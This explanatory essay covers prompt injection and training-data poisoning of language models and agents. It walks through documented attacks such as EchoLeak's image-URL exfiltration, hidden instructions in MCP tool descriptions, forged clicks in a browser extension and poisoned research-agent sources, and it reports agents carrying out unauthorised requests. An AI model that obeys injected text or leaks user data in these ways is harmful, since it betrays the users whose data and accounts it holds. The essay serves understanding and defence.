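# Prompt injection, and whether user conversations can poison later language models

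## How text reaches a language model and how training changes it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The attacker places text in the model's input, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Companies also train some new models partly on what people typed to older ones, so someone might plant text in a chat today to change a later model. Judging either risk requires knowing how text reaches a model while it is running and how training changes the model.

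### One sequence of tokens

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training determines these numbers, and ordinary use does not change them. The model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the response is complete. The model's context is all the text it can use when it produces a response.

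In a modern product the context holds much more than the user's question, especially if the product is an agent, a language model that can act through tools such as email or a browser. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that runs agents, lists the provider's policy, user requests, the model's earlier responses, tool results, stored notes and messages from other agents. If someone asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, the model receives a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's instructions, then the request, then the text of every message in the inbox, including those from strangers.

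OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives every message a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The role determines the message's authority. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, while tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. OpenAI still placed this "chain of command" at the core of its approach in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026). According to *When Context Gets Root*, Anthropic's Claude has a similar but explicitly less strict ranking.

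The labels also reach the model as tokens, in the same sequence as everything else. Training teaches a model to treat text after a developer label differently from text after a tool label, but nothing in an ordinary model enforces this learned tendency. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats labels and separators as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

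*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) traces the difficulty of separating instructions from data to the first step of the computation. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using one table for all text. The word "send" gets the same numbers whether a developer or a stranger wrote it, and its position in the sequence doesn't prove who put it there.

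Later layers mix each token with its surroundings, so their representations may carry some trace of where the text came from. For equal amounts of trusted and untrusted text, Pant and colleagues give the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart as ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of their internal representations. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The distributions must overlap in the embedding table, because instructions and data share a vocabulary. The paper assumes but does not prove that they also overlap in later layers, so that part of the argument needs measurements.

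In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With correct labels, the classifier assigned the model's private reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. Without labels, the figure was 83%. When the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text, it was 85% again and the probability of "user" was only 2%, which shows that the style of the text had outweighed its label.

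Ye and colleagues report results similar to those from the gardening conversation for other roles and models. They also examined 1,000 attempts to use injected text to make agents leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier showed the least confusion about roles and 70% where it showed the most. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds.

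*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes a comparable problem that telephone networks once had. They carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the network. Engineers fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. Language models usually have no such channel. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that their argument would not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately.

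### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He chose it by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which an attacker types database commands into a form and careless software pastes them into a query. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, was supposed to translate a text but instead followed an instruction contained in it. Willison has since stressed in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) that he named the flaw and did not discover it.

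Goodside's case is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the model's input. In indirect prompt injection, the attack arrives in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had assumed that the person attacking a model was the person using it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches outside text, a stranger can write part of the context without access to the application, and they demonstrated this on real products. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives an everyday example in which a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden an instruction in a CV telling the model to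 approve it.

In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user gets the model to break its own rules, typically to obtain something its maker forbids. This doesn't require an outsider's text in the context or a developer's instructions to override. A user who makes a translation app talk like a pirate has performed a direct injection but not a jailbreak, because this breaks no rule set by the model's maker. A single piece of text can do both if it overrides a developer's instructions to extract forbidden content.

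Researchers and writers use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024) insisted that prompt injection and jailbreaking are different, and later complained that people who hear the term guess its meaning. Greshake and colleagues count bypassing content restrictions as prompt injection, and Ye and colleagues include jailbreaks that imitate a more authoritative role. So two studies that report success rates for "prompt injection" may have measured different things.

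### The stages of training

None of these attacks changes the model's weights. The weights change only through training, which developers usually do in several stages. The order below is standard, but developers freely repeat and combine the stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and have the model predict each token from those before it. If the model assigns probability p to the actual next token, its penalty is −log p, which is small when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. User conversations can enter the pretraining text if people publish their chats and a web crawler collects them, or if a company adds its own chat logs.

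Instruction tuning comes next. The arithmetic is much the same, but the text is now example conversations with good responses, laid out with the role labels described above. People write some of the examples, and other models generate some. A company can also take real users' requests from its logs and either keep its model's responses or write better ones.

In preference tuning, developers make the model more likely to produce responses that people rated well and less likely to produce responses they rated badly. A common method first builds a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score r. The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is modelled as 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Developers fit the scores to people's actual choices and then adjust the main model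 towards high-scoring responses. The choices can come from paid raters or from users who press a thumbs-up button or pick the better of two replies.

Training can use signals from users other than deliberate ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's response. Hearts are rare, but the researchers chose them because they are unambiguous and correlate with longer-term satisfaction. Other possible signals the researchers name include the tone of the user's next message and whether the user returns the next day.

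The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a reward model, or a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is right. (The main step of preference tuning is often reinforcement learning too, so accounts of training divide the stages differently.) User conversations can supply the tasks, and users' reactions can shape the scores. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains on users' written feedback together with their long-term conversation history. Its experiments used a fixed collection of conversations. As a next step, the paper recommends that a deployed model keep learning from the people using it.

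To exploit any of these stages, an attacker has to get material into the training data. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) call this data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies the data and the victim does the training. They reserve "model poisoning" for attackers who, unlike a chatbot's users, also control the training procedure. Many poisoning attacks aim to create a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. Other attacks need no trigger and aim to shift the model's responses on a whole subject.

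### How far an effect can reach

Text can therefore influence a model's later responses by three routes, and they differ in how many people they reach.

Text in a language model's context affects the model only until that conversation ends, and the next user's context does not contain it. However, text on a public web page can enter many separate conversations for as long as search tools keep finding it.

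Prompt injection can affect the same user's later conversations through stored memory, which is the notes some assistants save from one conversation and add to the context of later ones. An injected instruction that gets into those notes can return long after the original page or email is gone. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. The model's weights don't change, and deleting the note removes the instruction.

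Text that changes a model's weights can affect every user of the model. This route is slow and uncertain because a company has to collect the text, keep it through any filtering, train on it, and release the resulting checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. Removing the effect afterwards means more training or going back to an earlier checkpoint, since there is no note or page to delete.

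People often confuse the first route with the third, as an episode from early 2026 shows. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He cited a championship that does not exist and put himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating the ranking, though Claude did not. Schneier (2026) quoted Germain's account under the heading *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Gizmodo, in *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, likewise blamed companies for scraping the web and feeding the text into their models without vetting it.

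The timing makes training a very unlikely explanation. Two companies would have had to collect the page, train on it and release new weights, all within a day. A live web search needs only to find the page and place it in the context. Other details also suggest live search. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said he had also invented some hula-hooping traffic police. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary brought up his website. Gizmodo found that ChatGPT later linked to the hot-dog page while dismissing its contents. After Germain added a line to the page denying that it was satire, the chatbots seemed for a while to take it more seriously, as they might if they were fetching the current version. The public evidence indicates that the page influenced the chatbots through the context, but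 only the companies' records of what each chatbot retrieved could settle the matter.

The page made false statements about a subject almost nobody else had written about, and the chatbots repeated them. It gave them no instructions, so strictly speaking this was not prompt injection either. A crawler may since have collected the page for a future training set, which would be a real case of false text entering training data. Asking a later model about hot-dog-eating journalists with web search switched off would test this, though by then the training data will also include news coverage of the stunt.

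## How prompt injection has worked against deployed systems

The hot-dog page changed only what chatbots told people. An agent can also send email, edit files or spend money, so a stranger's text can do more damage when an agent reads it. Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated such attacks on products in ordinary use, but there is much less evidence that criminals have succeeded with them.

### The steps of an indirect attack

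In an indirect attack, the attacker first has to put text somewhere the agent can read it, such as the user's inbox, a public web page or a product review. The agent then has to fetch that text, which may not happen if a search tool picks only a few documents out of thousands.

Next, the model has to treat the injected text as an instruction. Role labels make this less likely but don't prevent it. Any filter that screens incoming text also has to miss the injection. Because software picks each token partly at random, the same text can work on one run and fail on the next.

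The agent must then have a tool that can carry out the instruction and permission to use it. Many products ask the user to approve each action. In those products, the attack works only if the user has turned approval off or the approval box shows too little for the user to notice anything wrong.

Finally, the attack has to make the system send data out or change something. Email is an obvious way to send data, but displaying an image can also work. A browser fetches an image by sending its address to the server that hosts it. If the address contains the user's data, whoever runs the server receives it.

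Willison argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is dangerous when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send data to outsiders. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, even if the model follows the injected instructions. A single email tool can meet all three conditions, because the inbox holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send replies.

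Willison lists 14 products in which he had seen such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for iPhones. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. This fix works when one company controls the whole product, but a user who connects tools from several sources can combine the three conditions even if none of the makers did.

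These conditions apply to stealing data. To delete files or place an order, an attacker needs only untrusted content and a tool that can perform the action.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, files, internal web pages and Teams chats and adding what it finds to its context. Outsiders who can't log in to a company's Copilot can still get text into its context by emailing an employee. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, used this to build an attack it named EchoLeak.

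*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack. The attacker sends the victim one email containing instructions. When the victim later asks Copilot about a subject the email seems to cover, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own documents. The model follows the instructions, picks out sensitive information and puts it into the address of an image. The victim's browser requests the image automatically, which sends the information to the attacker. The attack is "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click anything, although they do have to use Copilot.

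The researchers bypassed several safeguards. Microsoft's classifier for blocking prompt injections missed the email, which was worded like ordinary instructions for its human recipient. Copilot removed links to outside sites but did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services could pass a request on to any other server. Copilot would normally have cited the email as a source, but the injected text got the model to leave it out.

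The link and image problems were ordinary software errors that could be fixed in the usual ways. The classifier's failure is harder to fix because workplace email is full of legitimate instructions. Ravia suggests looking instead for external text that causes a model to access internal data. Aim Security sells a product based on that idea, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) could have exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any document it had retrieved. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything. The flaw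 was in a real product, and Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but it had no known victims.

In June 2026, after the patch, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw of this kind in Copilot. The flaw, which Microsoft classified as command injection, let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network.

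### Invariant Labs and the malicious tool server

Users often connect agents to outside software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers the agent a set of tools, and the written description of each tool goes into the model's context. In April 2025 Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, showed that whoever runs a server can hide instructions in these descriptions.

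Invariant Labs built a tool that seemed only to add two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent (*MCP Security Notification*, 2025). The tool's description contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents to the tool. Cursor sent the tool's server the user's login keys for other computers and a settings file that typically holds credentials for other services. The agent asked the user for approval first, but the approval box hid most of what Cursor was about to send.

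In a second test, the researchers connected Cursor to both a trusted email tool and the malicious server. The description of the malicious server's tool contained a false rule about email, and Cursor sent every message to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. Cursor never had to use the malicious tool, because the tool's description was already in its context.

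Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) applied the method to an agent with access to a user's WhatsApp account. The server showed a harmless description when the user approved it and switched to a malicious one the next time it started. The agent then sent the user's chat history to the attacker in a WhatsApp message. The approval box for that message appeared to contain only a short greeting, because the stolen text was out of sight to the right. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the theft, because the user had given the agent access to the messages.

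These attacks require the victim to install the attacker's server. Two days after the WhatsApp post, the researchers added a version that doesn't require this. A message from a stranger was enough to make the agent leak the user's contacts, though this version took more work. Invariant Labs suggested that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, which would fit the ranking of roles that developers train into them.

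The researchers attacked their own set-ups, and neither post describes real victims or a fix by Cursor. Invariant Labs recommended that software show users the full tool descriptions, detect later changes to them and restrict how data flows between servers. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak with a patch, but no single company could have fixed this whole problem that way, because the server, the agent and the email tool can all come from different makers.

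### The attacks of July 2026

Of the attacks that research teams published in July 2026, GitLost fits Willison's three conditions most closely. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has a feature called Agentic Workflows that lets an agent read the issues people post about a project and act on them. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026), the security firm Noma Labs put hidden instructions in an issue. A misconfigured agent with access to a private repository read the issue and published the repository's contents.

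The default settings of coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were enough to let Elad Meged of Novee Security steal credentials from the companies' own repositories, as Witts (2026) reported in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* traces much of the weakness to the software around the model, which manages its tools and permissions. The three companies shipped similar defaults, so organisations that used the agents in automated work could have had the same weakness.

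An injection can also change the agent's own configuration. Hyrax's *August 2026* (2026), a vendor blog post, describes a flaw that researchers at Intezer and Kodem Security found in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Hidden instructions on a web page could make Kiro rewrite the file that lists its tool servers, without asking the user. The post classifies the flaw as a way for prompt injection to run the attacker's code. The attack requires only an agent that reads untrusted pages and can edit its own configuration, even if the agent has no private data at the start.

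Researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and a company called Largosoft developed an attack that uses no injected instructions. In what they call agent data injection, the attacker supplies false facts about the agent's surroundings, such as who sent an email or what a button does. In an example from FPT IS's *Agent Data Injection*, a user asks an agent to summarise a product's reviews, and a fake review misleads the agent into clicking the button that buys the product. A filter that looks for commands could miss this, because the agent still acts as if it is carrying out the user's request.

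The month's most publicised flaw was in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks on Claude's website, but Manifold Security found that it did not check whether a person had made the click. Another extension could therefore fake a click and start a task that read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the other extension must already be able to run code on Claude's website. By default the user must also approve the task, but users can turn this approval step off. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 with approval on and 9.6 with it off.

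Anthropic had responded to an earlier flaw in May by limiting outside callers to the fixed list of tasks, so they could no longer submit arbitrary requests. Manifold reported that the forged clicks still worked on 7 July, eight versions later. The extension had presented the forged request as the user's own, so the attack did not rely on the model confusing one source of instructions with another. Better training of the model would not fix the extension's missing check.

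The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) groups this flaw with three other findings and calls them all the same, though they are quite different. In one, an email planted a false entry in an agent's stored memory, which is prompt injection with a longer-lasting effect. Another was data poisoning, which changed the model's weights. Researchers at the security company Semgrep spent about an hour and less than £75 training a downloadable model on ten tainted examples, after which it wrote code containing a security hole.

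For six weeks, the security firm PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Dropbox, and 931 of them changed. Their makers added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Dropbox's connector went from eight tools to 24, four of which could destroy data. The study involved no attacks, and most of the changes were presumably improvements. But a user who approved a connector in June may have been using one with different powers in July, and Invariant Labs had deliberately exploited this kind of change after approval.

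Companies have fixed some prompt injection flaws without much publicity. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the three companies paid researchers who had hijacked their agents, but the companies kept quiet about the flaws. Public lists of incidents are therefore probably incomplete.

### Research agents and pages anyone can edit

A deep-research agent turns a user's question into many web searches and writes a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech tested whether consulting many sources keeps one dishonest page from having much influence on the report. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription.

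In three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 17–23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same pages kept coming up for different questions, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison group. An attacker therefore doesn't need to guess the user's wording or the agent's searches.

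The researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added about 13 words to one page's listing to promote an invented product or business. They posted nothing online. They chose the public page that each system retrieved most often for the topic. The agent saw the added text only if it found that page by itself.

| System | Agent retrieved the altered page | Report named the invention, if retrieved | Report named the invention, overall |
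|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 is about 30.7%. The 38–51% range in the paper's abstract applies only when the agent has retrieved the altered page. Across all questions, between a fifth and a little over a third of reports named the invention.

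The planted text often worked when it was a small share of what the agents retrieved. When they received whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words added to the end of each of three targeted pages, the planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved. The reports still named the invention in 30–53% of the runs that retrieved it. Results also varied by subject. With the short version, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports after retrieval, depending on the system, compared with 0–30% for an invented cryptocurrency investment.

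After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said that people were already attempting such manipulation there. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM. The agent retrieved the altered text for 99 of them, and 46 reports, or 10% of the total, recommended a compound that does not exist.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so these figures may overstate the risk with newer models. Testing the attack on commercial systems would have required publishing false text on the live web, so the researchers examined only those systems' citations. Sites where the public can post accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research, but only three of the 748 from OpenAI Deep Research. The study did not measure how long moderators would leave planted posts up. The planted text always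 came last on the page, which made the attack harder.

The planted text was a recommendation and contained no command, so this attack resembles the hot-dog page more than EchoLeak. It could work even on a model that ignored all outside instructions, because the agent has to rely on some of what it reads. Excluding sites where anyone can post would block the attack but also remove useful first-hand advice. When the researchers tested this exclusion on Co-STORM, an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they doubt that the score captures what users would lose.

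### Evidence of criminal use

Apart from the reports by Reddit moderators, all these cases come from researchers who wanted to expose a weakness. The security company Palo Alto Networks looks for real attacks in data from its products. In March 2026 its research team, Unit 42, reported hidden instructions on live websites. The apparent aims of these instructions included promoting a phishing site, triggering payments, leaking data and deleting databases. Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for writing or hiding the instructions.

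The clearest criminal case was a page advertising "military glasses" with a false discount and made-up customer comments. It contained 24 hidden injection attempts, apparently meant to make an AI ad checker approve the scam. Unit 42 called this the first reported case of its kind but knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker. It could seldom see whether attacks succeeded, so it graded them by what the attacker intended. A "critical" rating in its report can therefore describe text that never affected any system.

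Google searched the public web more broadly and found less to worry about. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* says Google drew on 2–3 billion crawled pages a month, including blogs and forums but not social media. Google's report, excerpted in Shamelessly Plugged's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026), attributes most of the injections to individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Some injections were meant to make an assistant delete all the files on its user's computer, but Google thought these simple attempts were unlikely to succeed. The search could not cover private email or company documents, where an attack like EchoLeak would appear.

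Injection attempts may be growing quickly. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* says that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. The company infers that indirect injection is becoming more important in practice, because longer payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive in documents or through agents.

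Such counts are good evidence that people are attempting prompt injection. The increase is harder to interpret, because it could also come from better detectors, different customers or more testing by security staff. Length is also only a rough sign that an injection was indirect. Detectors can also count harmless text, such as articles that quote attacks. Unit 42's article quotes so many that it opens with a notice that AI agents should not obey them. The counts omit attacks that no detector recognised, and they don't show how many attacks succeeded, which would require records of what the agents did after reading the text.

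Criminals also have simpler ways than prompt injection to exploit agents. One attacker copied the code of Postmark's legitimate email tool, an MCP server, added a line that secretly sent the attacker a copy of every message, and published the result under the same name. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, a researcher calls it the first malicious MCP server found in real use and estimates the traffic at 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. The added line was ordinary code, so the theft didn't depend on the model following an injected instruction.

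## Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Patches closed most of the individual vulnerabilities described so far, but none changed how a model reads text. Some people think the underlying flaw is inherent in language models, so developers must build systems that stay safe even when an attack deceives the model. Others think training, classifiers and monitoring can make successful attacks rare enough to manage, much as banks manage card fraud. Both sides accept that nobody has a complete fix today. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026, as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

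### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection, the database attack that gave prompt injection its name, does have a reliable fix. With a parameterised query, the programmer gives the database a command containing blanks and supplies the user's text separately to fill them. The database never interprets that text as a command.

David C argues that this works because databases already process instructions and data differently, so the fix only has to enforce that distinction. Language models have no such distinction, and role labels and training only try to add one. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

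David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its access for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain the use of every tool the model has. If they couldn't tolerate that, a language model may be the wrong choice. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of data leaks. Similar leaks could happen as companies add language models to most of their software.

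This argument explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore injected text, but it doesn't establish how often attacks must succeed. People also receive instructions and information through the same eyes and ears, yet most office workers can refuse a stranger's request to wire money.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a December post about the company's browser, makes a similar comparison to online scams and says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI sells agents and has an interest in playing the problem down, which makes the admission more credible. But the company also expects that finding and fixing attacks quickly will keep reducing the risk, so the post partly supports both views.

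### Why legitimacy depends on context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would not be enough to eliminate prompt injection. In one of their examples, an email requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The statement about approval is a factual claim, and whether the agent should act depends on whether it is true. An agent that ignored all such claims would also ignore genuine approvals.

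Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In that theory, whether sharing information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may be shared. They apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by supplying a false answer to one of them that would make the action appropriate if it were true, such as a forged sender or an authorisation the user never gave.

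Their impossibility proof compares a legitimate request with an attack that produces exactly the same evidence, including everything the agent can check. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it must act with the same probability p in both cases. It therefore carries out a share p of the attacks and refuses a share 1 − p of the legitimate requests, so the two error rates add to 1. For example, an agent that acts 90% of the time refuses only 10% of the legitimate requests but carries out 90% of the attacks.

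Better training can't improve this trade-off, but the agent could improve it by getting better evidence. It could ask the user, check a cryptographic signature or look up the approval in the company's records. The proof applies only where two situations are indistinguishable, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show that such a pair always exists. They argue informally that attackers can invent an unlimited range of stories, while each check covers only some of them. That seems right for an assistant that can act freely in someone's inbox, but less convincing for a refund system that pays only after finding the approval in a database.

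The researchers also tested existing defences on 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed an authorisation that the user hadn't given. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a Meta classifier for detecting injections, scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers received only the email, without the user's request, so even a much better classifier would have struggled to judge whether the claim was true.

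Training against injection made one model behave worse. When the user asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have sent any email. Llama 3.3, an open-weight Meta model, sent one in 50% of cases with the neutral emails and 54% with those claiming authority. SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, sent one in 85% and 88%. The researchers suggest that this training may have targeted familiar attack patterns, or assumed a simpler setting in which outside text never justifies an action. The result comes from one model, with instructions that allowed some actions, so it doesn't show that such training usually has this effect.

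Two further experiments involved no attacker. In the first, a user gave an agent authority over one kind of task, and a sender later asked for something outside that authority. With no earlier conversation, three models carried out 30–36% of these requests. After up to ten legitimate requests had shown what the user meant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 7%, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 still carried out about 24%.

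In the second, one email thread contained both an authorised request and an unauthorised one. GPT-5.2 acted on the unauthorised request in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. Vague permissions therefore cause some failures that look like gullibility, and users and developers can make those permissions clearer.

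### The Defense Trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, April 2026) presents a mathematical result on the narrower question of whether a program that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can make every response safe. The paper calls such a program a wrapper.

Let X be the space of possible prompts. A function f gives each prompt a score for how badly the model behaves in response. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ and unsafe if its score is above τ. The wrapper D turns each prompt x into another prompt, D(x). The theorem assumes the following:

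- X is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and any two different prompts have neighbourhoods that don't overlap.
- f is continuous, so small changes to a prompt make small changes to its score, and X contains both safe and unsafe prompts.
- D is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- D is utility-preserving, meaning that it leaves every safe prompt exactly as it was.

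Under these assumptions D can't be complete, which would mean that f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt.

For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and the threshold τ is 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, because they are safe. These numbers approach 0.5, so continuity forces the wrapper to leave 0.5 unchanged too, even though its score is not below the threshold.

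The general proof has the same structure. The set of prompts that D leaves unchanged is closed, meaning it includes its boundary points. It contains the safe region, so it also contains that region's boundary. The safe region is open because f is continuous. In a connected space, an open set that is neither empty nor the whole space can't also be closed, so the safe region has at least one boundary point z outside it. D leaves z unchanged, and f(z) = τ because f is continuous. Bhatt and colleagues verified the theory in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

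The conclusion fails if any of the main assumptions is dropped. In the numerical example, a wrapper could replace every number from 0.5 upwards with 0. That would leave safe prompts unchanged and make every result safe, but the jump at 0.5 makes the wrapper discontinuous. Many real filters have such a jump because they either let a prompt through or block it. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, output filters or human review. It also doesn't rule out training the model or changing its architecture, either of which could change f. In their data, GPT-5 Mini never scored above the threshold of 0.5, so there were no unsafe prompts and the theorem didn't apply.

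The failure that the theorem guarantees may also be harmless, since it concerns a prompt exactly on the threshold. The paper proves that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe, but only if the score rises more steeply near the threshold than the wrapper can pull it down.

Real prompts are sequences of separate tokens and don't form a connected space. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove instead that a complete, utility-preserving wrapper must give at least two different prompts the same rewrite. This is hardly an obstacle, because a wrapper that replaces an attack with a harmless prompt already gives both prompts the same rewrite. The experiments also measured requests for unsafe content, which are closer to jailbreaks than to indirect injection. The theorem is correct, but it supports the first view much less than the arguments about tokens and context do.

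### Making successful attacks rare

The second view is that developers don't need a guarantee if several imperfect defences together stop nearly all attacks. Anthropic says its defences for Claude's browser extension include training the model, scanning what it reads and paying people to attack it.

The company trains Claude on simulated web pages containing injections, using reinforcement learning to reward it for recognising the injected instructions and refusing to follow them. Some of the instructions are written to seem urgent or official. This can teach a model to be generally suspicious, but it may learn little about kinds of attack that are missing from its training.

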